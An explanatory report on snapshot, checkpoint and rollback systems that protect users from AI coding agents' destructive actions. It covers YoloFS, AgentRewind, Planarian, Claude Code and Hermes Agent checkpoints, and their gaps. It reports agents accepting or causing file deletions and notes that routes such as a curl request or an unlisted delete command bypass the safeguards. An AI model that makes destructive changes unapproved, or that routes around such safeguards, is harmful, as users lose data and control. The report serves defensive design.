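YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, sits on top of the computer's ordinary file system. The agent software runs every command inside it. Commands can use the existing files, but any changes go to a separate store, and the real files don't change until the user approves. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without confirmation prompts.

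Suppose a project contains a file, `notes.txt`, and a folder, `src`. The agent's first command edits `notes.txt`. Its second runs a formatting tool that edits `notes.txt` again and deletes `src`.

1. When the first command opens `notes.txt` for writing, YoloFS copies the file to the store, and the command edits the copy. A map in memory directs later commands to that copy. YoloFS also records the change in a journal.
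2. When the command ends, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal. This marker is the snapshot. It copies no files, so it takes almost no time. It also raises a counter, called the generation, from 0 to 1.
3. The second command opens `notes.txt` for writing. The stored copy belongs to generation 0, so YoloFS keeps it and creates a new version for generation 1. For `src`, YoloFS only marks the path as deleted, and the real folder stays on the disk.
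4. YoloFS adds another marker, works out what changed since the previous one, and shows the agent a summary: `notes.txt` modified, `src` deleted.
5. The agent decides that a formatting tool should not delete source code and "travels" back to the first marker. YoloFS rebuilds its map from the journal up to that point, which brings back `src` and the first edit of `notes.txt`. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.
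6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent has no permission to commit.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS also lets the user block paths or require approval before an agent opens them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code asked the user 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Its success rate was about the same (99% and 98%).

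YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB file at speeds within 2% of the ordinary file system's. In a longer test that involved building and patching the Linux kernel, the only notable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. But the 1 GB file was already in the store, so the speed test left out the initial copy. Changing one row in a 50 GB database file would mean copying the whole file first, which takes 100 seconds at 500 MB per second. The next command to change the file would presumably copy it again. A file system with block-level copy-on-write would store only the changed blocks.

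### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a build script also deleted source files, and a test runner deleted the test data. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. Some commands were readable scripts, and three were compiled programs with no source code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, did the tasks with and without YoloFS, and nobody told it to look for damage.

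Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. When a lint program, which should only check code for errors, deleted two files, the agent said this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletion.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. An installer replaced the project's settings, including `.env`, with defaults, and a repair tool reset two settings files. These changes all looked like part of the job. YoloFS still held them back, so the user could have rejected them, but only by reading the summary more critically than the agent did.

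Eleven tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate. The summaries were also short. Two deleted files stand out in a tiny project, but an agent could easily overlook them in a build that changes 2,000 files.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested a similar idea on 82 longer engineering tasks. Their system saves the workspace and the conversation at each decision the model makes, and lets the agent return to any of these points with notes on what went wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without the system and 87.8% with it. When the agent could rewind the conversation but not the files, so that later changes stayed in the workspace, it completed only 43.9%, fewer than with no rewinding.

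In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran a tool with a wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files to fix them. Without rewinding, the agent later created new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, it restored the originals, kept its finished repairs and reran the tool with the right setting.

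After each submission, a program told the agents in this study which requirement they had failed, help that ordinary users rarely provide. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Most of the runs involved answering questions, so the figures may not apply to deleted files, which are easier to detect than false beliefs.

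Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. Notes about the failed attempt can help the agent avoid repeating it, and without them AgentRewind's success rate fell to 51.2%.

### Planarian: snapshots with remote changes

YoloFS protects only files, while the runtime in *Planarian* also saves running programs and can reverse some changes on remote services. It runs the agent's commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. To take a snapshot, it pauses the container, saves the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, and takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files. It then records its position in the list of remote requests the agent has sent and resumes the container.

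Many remote services have no snapshots that the agent could use, so Planarian records a compensating action for each request, which is a second request that reverses the first. The prototype does this for SQL databases through a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and the database. If the agent sends `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 17`, the proxy saves row 17, deletes it and records which rows changed, all in a single transaction. To undo the deletion, it puts the saved row back. To undo several requests, it reverses the latest one first, so that each reversal starts from the state its request left behind.

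The proxy rejects any request it can't make reversible, but it can't stop requests that bypass it. An agent with network access and a token, like the one at PocketOS, could send a deletion request directly from the container with `curl`. The saved rows also appear to be in the same database as the originals, since one transaction writes both. If so, deleting the volume would also delete the saved rows, as happened to PocketOS's snapshots.

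To measure the overhead, the researchers recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with and without snapshots. They compared Planarian with full snapshots, which save all of the container's processes and changed files every time. Terminal-Bench and DevOps-Gym are collections of command-line and software-operations tasks.

| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
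| 9 system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, including remote changes | 3% | Not tested |

On the Terminal-Bench tasks, Planarian spent 89% less time on snapshots and rollbacks than the full-snapshot system. It saves only what has changed, and it does so while the model is writing its next tool call. If the model needs ten seconds and the snapshot takes one, the user waits no longer than usual. A faster model would leave less time to take the snapshot. Most of the tasks also wrote little to disk, so the overhead may be higher than 1% for jobs that constantly rewrite large files.

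### Checkpoints in Claude Code and Hermes Agent

Claude Code and Hermes Agent, a program from the AI company Nous Research, both automatically make copies called checkpoints. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*.

| | Claude Code | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every user prompt | The agent's file tools and a fixed list of shell commands, at most once per folder per turn |
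| What it saves | Files that the agent changes with its editing tools | The project folder, without files over 10 MB or folders such as `node_modules` |
| Changes by shell commands | Not covered | Covered if the command is on the list, which includes `rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `sed -i` and `git reset` |
| Storage | With the saved conversation | A separate git store in `~/.hermes/checkpoints/store/` |
| Retention | The 100 latest checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days after the session last saved one | 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total; deleted after 7 days without use |
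| Default | On | Off |

Claude Code's checkpoints don't record changes made by shell commands, so they would not have saved the user profile that Opus 5 deleted or the 48,218 files lost through the mirror. They also miss most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for part of a task. Rewinding can therefore restore only part of a project. If Claude edits `app.py` with its editing tool and deletes `data.csv` with `rm`, rewinding brings back the old `app.py` but not `data.csv`. The same limit applies to agents that developers build with Anthropic's software kit, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

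Hermes Agent covers more, but like other filters, its list of commands misses some deletions, such as `find . -delete` or a Python script that deletes files. An earlier checkpoint from the same turn might still contain the lost files. If a snapshot fails, Hermes runs the command anyway, whereas AcaClaw blocks an edit that it can't back up.

Hermes never takes a snapshot of the whole home directory. It also stores its checkpoints there, so a command like `rm -rf "$HOME"` would delete the user's projects along with their checkpoints.

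Nous Research leaves checkpoints off by default because most users never roll back and the store takes up a lot of space. Gemini CLI's checkpoints are also off by default, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. Many users may first learn of the feature after a loss, when turning it on won't recover their files.

### What a rollback leaves behind and what it erases

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an agent's local state cannot undo what it has already done on outside services. If an agent pays an invoice and the user then restores the previous snapshot, the payment is not reversed, and the restored agent may have no memory of it and pay again. The researchers found reports of side-effect problems, mostly repeated tool calls, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none ensured that each call took effect only once. Fokou recommends asking a human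 before any irreversible action on an outside system.

A rollback can also leave an application's code and database mismatched. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and never restores the production database automatically. If the agent has renamed a column and updated the code to match, rolling back only the code makes the application look for the column under its old name.

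Restoring too much can destroy the user's later work. Replit warns that a rollback removes all changes made after the checkpoint, including edits to code. The user can move forward again, but changes made after the rollback start a separate branch of the history. In August 2025, a Cursor user reported in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* that a restore could not be undone, although Cursor had promised in the confirmation message that it could be.

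Hermes Agent tries to protect the user's edits by recording a hash of each file that the agent writes with its file tools. During a rollback, it skips any file that no longer matches its hash, assuming the user changed it. It also takes a snapshot of the current state before the rollback, so the user can undo the rollback. But a shell command that edits a file changes its hash too. If the agent writes `config.py` with a file tool and then garbles it with `sed -i`, Hermes would presumably skip the damaged file as a user edit. The `--all` option restores every file in the checkpoint, including any the user edited.

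Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the agent's remote data. If the agent updates a customer's address and a colleague then corrects it, rolling back replaces the correction with the original address. YoloFS has a similar weakness when the user commits. If the user edits a file on the real disk while the agent edits its own copy, committing the agent's version would presumably overwrite the user's, because the commit step does not merge them.

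When only part of a disk is damaged, it is safer to copy the missing files out of a snapshot than to roll back the whole disk. Suppose `/home` is a ZFS file system with a snapshot called `before-cleanup`, and an agent has deleted Anna's `vault` folder:

`cp -a /home/.zfs/snapshot/before-cleanup/anna/vault /home/anna/vault-restored`

This recovers the folder under a new name and leaves everything else as it is. `zfs rollback` would also bring back the folder, but it would erase everything anyone had written to `/home` since the snapshot.

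### Agent-made and automatic copies compared

Automatic snapshots include files that the agent didn't know it was about to change. In the cost rule, this raises *q*, the chance of having a good copy when the agent is wrong. But the software can save only what it controls. YoloFS runs only on Linux, while several of the losses in earlier sections happened on Windows. An agent, by contrast, can dump a remote database or copy a folder to another machine if it recognises the need.

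Frequent snapshots can take less time than one large copy. Planarian's 1% slowdown adds 36 seconds to an hour of work, which is how long an agent would need to copy 18 GB at 500 MB per second. Copying a single small folder is faster, but it only helps if the agent chooses the right folder.

Disk space can be a bigger problem than time. A snapshot keeps the contents of deleted files, so an agent that clears 700 GB from a full disk frees almost nothing until the snapshot expires. The software also can't distinguish accidental deletions from intentional ones, so automatic snapshots will keep a leaked key or a former customer's records even when the user asks the agent to remove them. The agent has read the request, so it can warn the user that copies remain.

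The agent's knowledge also makes it easier to find the right snapshot. After 300 commands, a label such as "before deleting the 2024 invoices" is more useful than a list of times, so Planarian stores a description with each snapshot.

The two methods work well together. The software can take a snapshot after every command and delete it after a few days. Before a risky step, the agent can label the latest snapshot, ask the software to keep it longer, and make its own copy of any remote data. The agent should not have permission to delete snapshots. If any contain a leaked key, it can list those snapshots for the user to delete.
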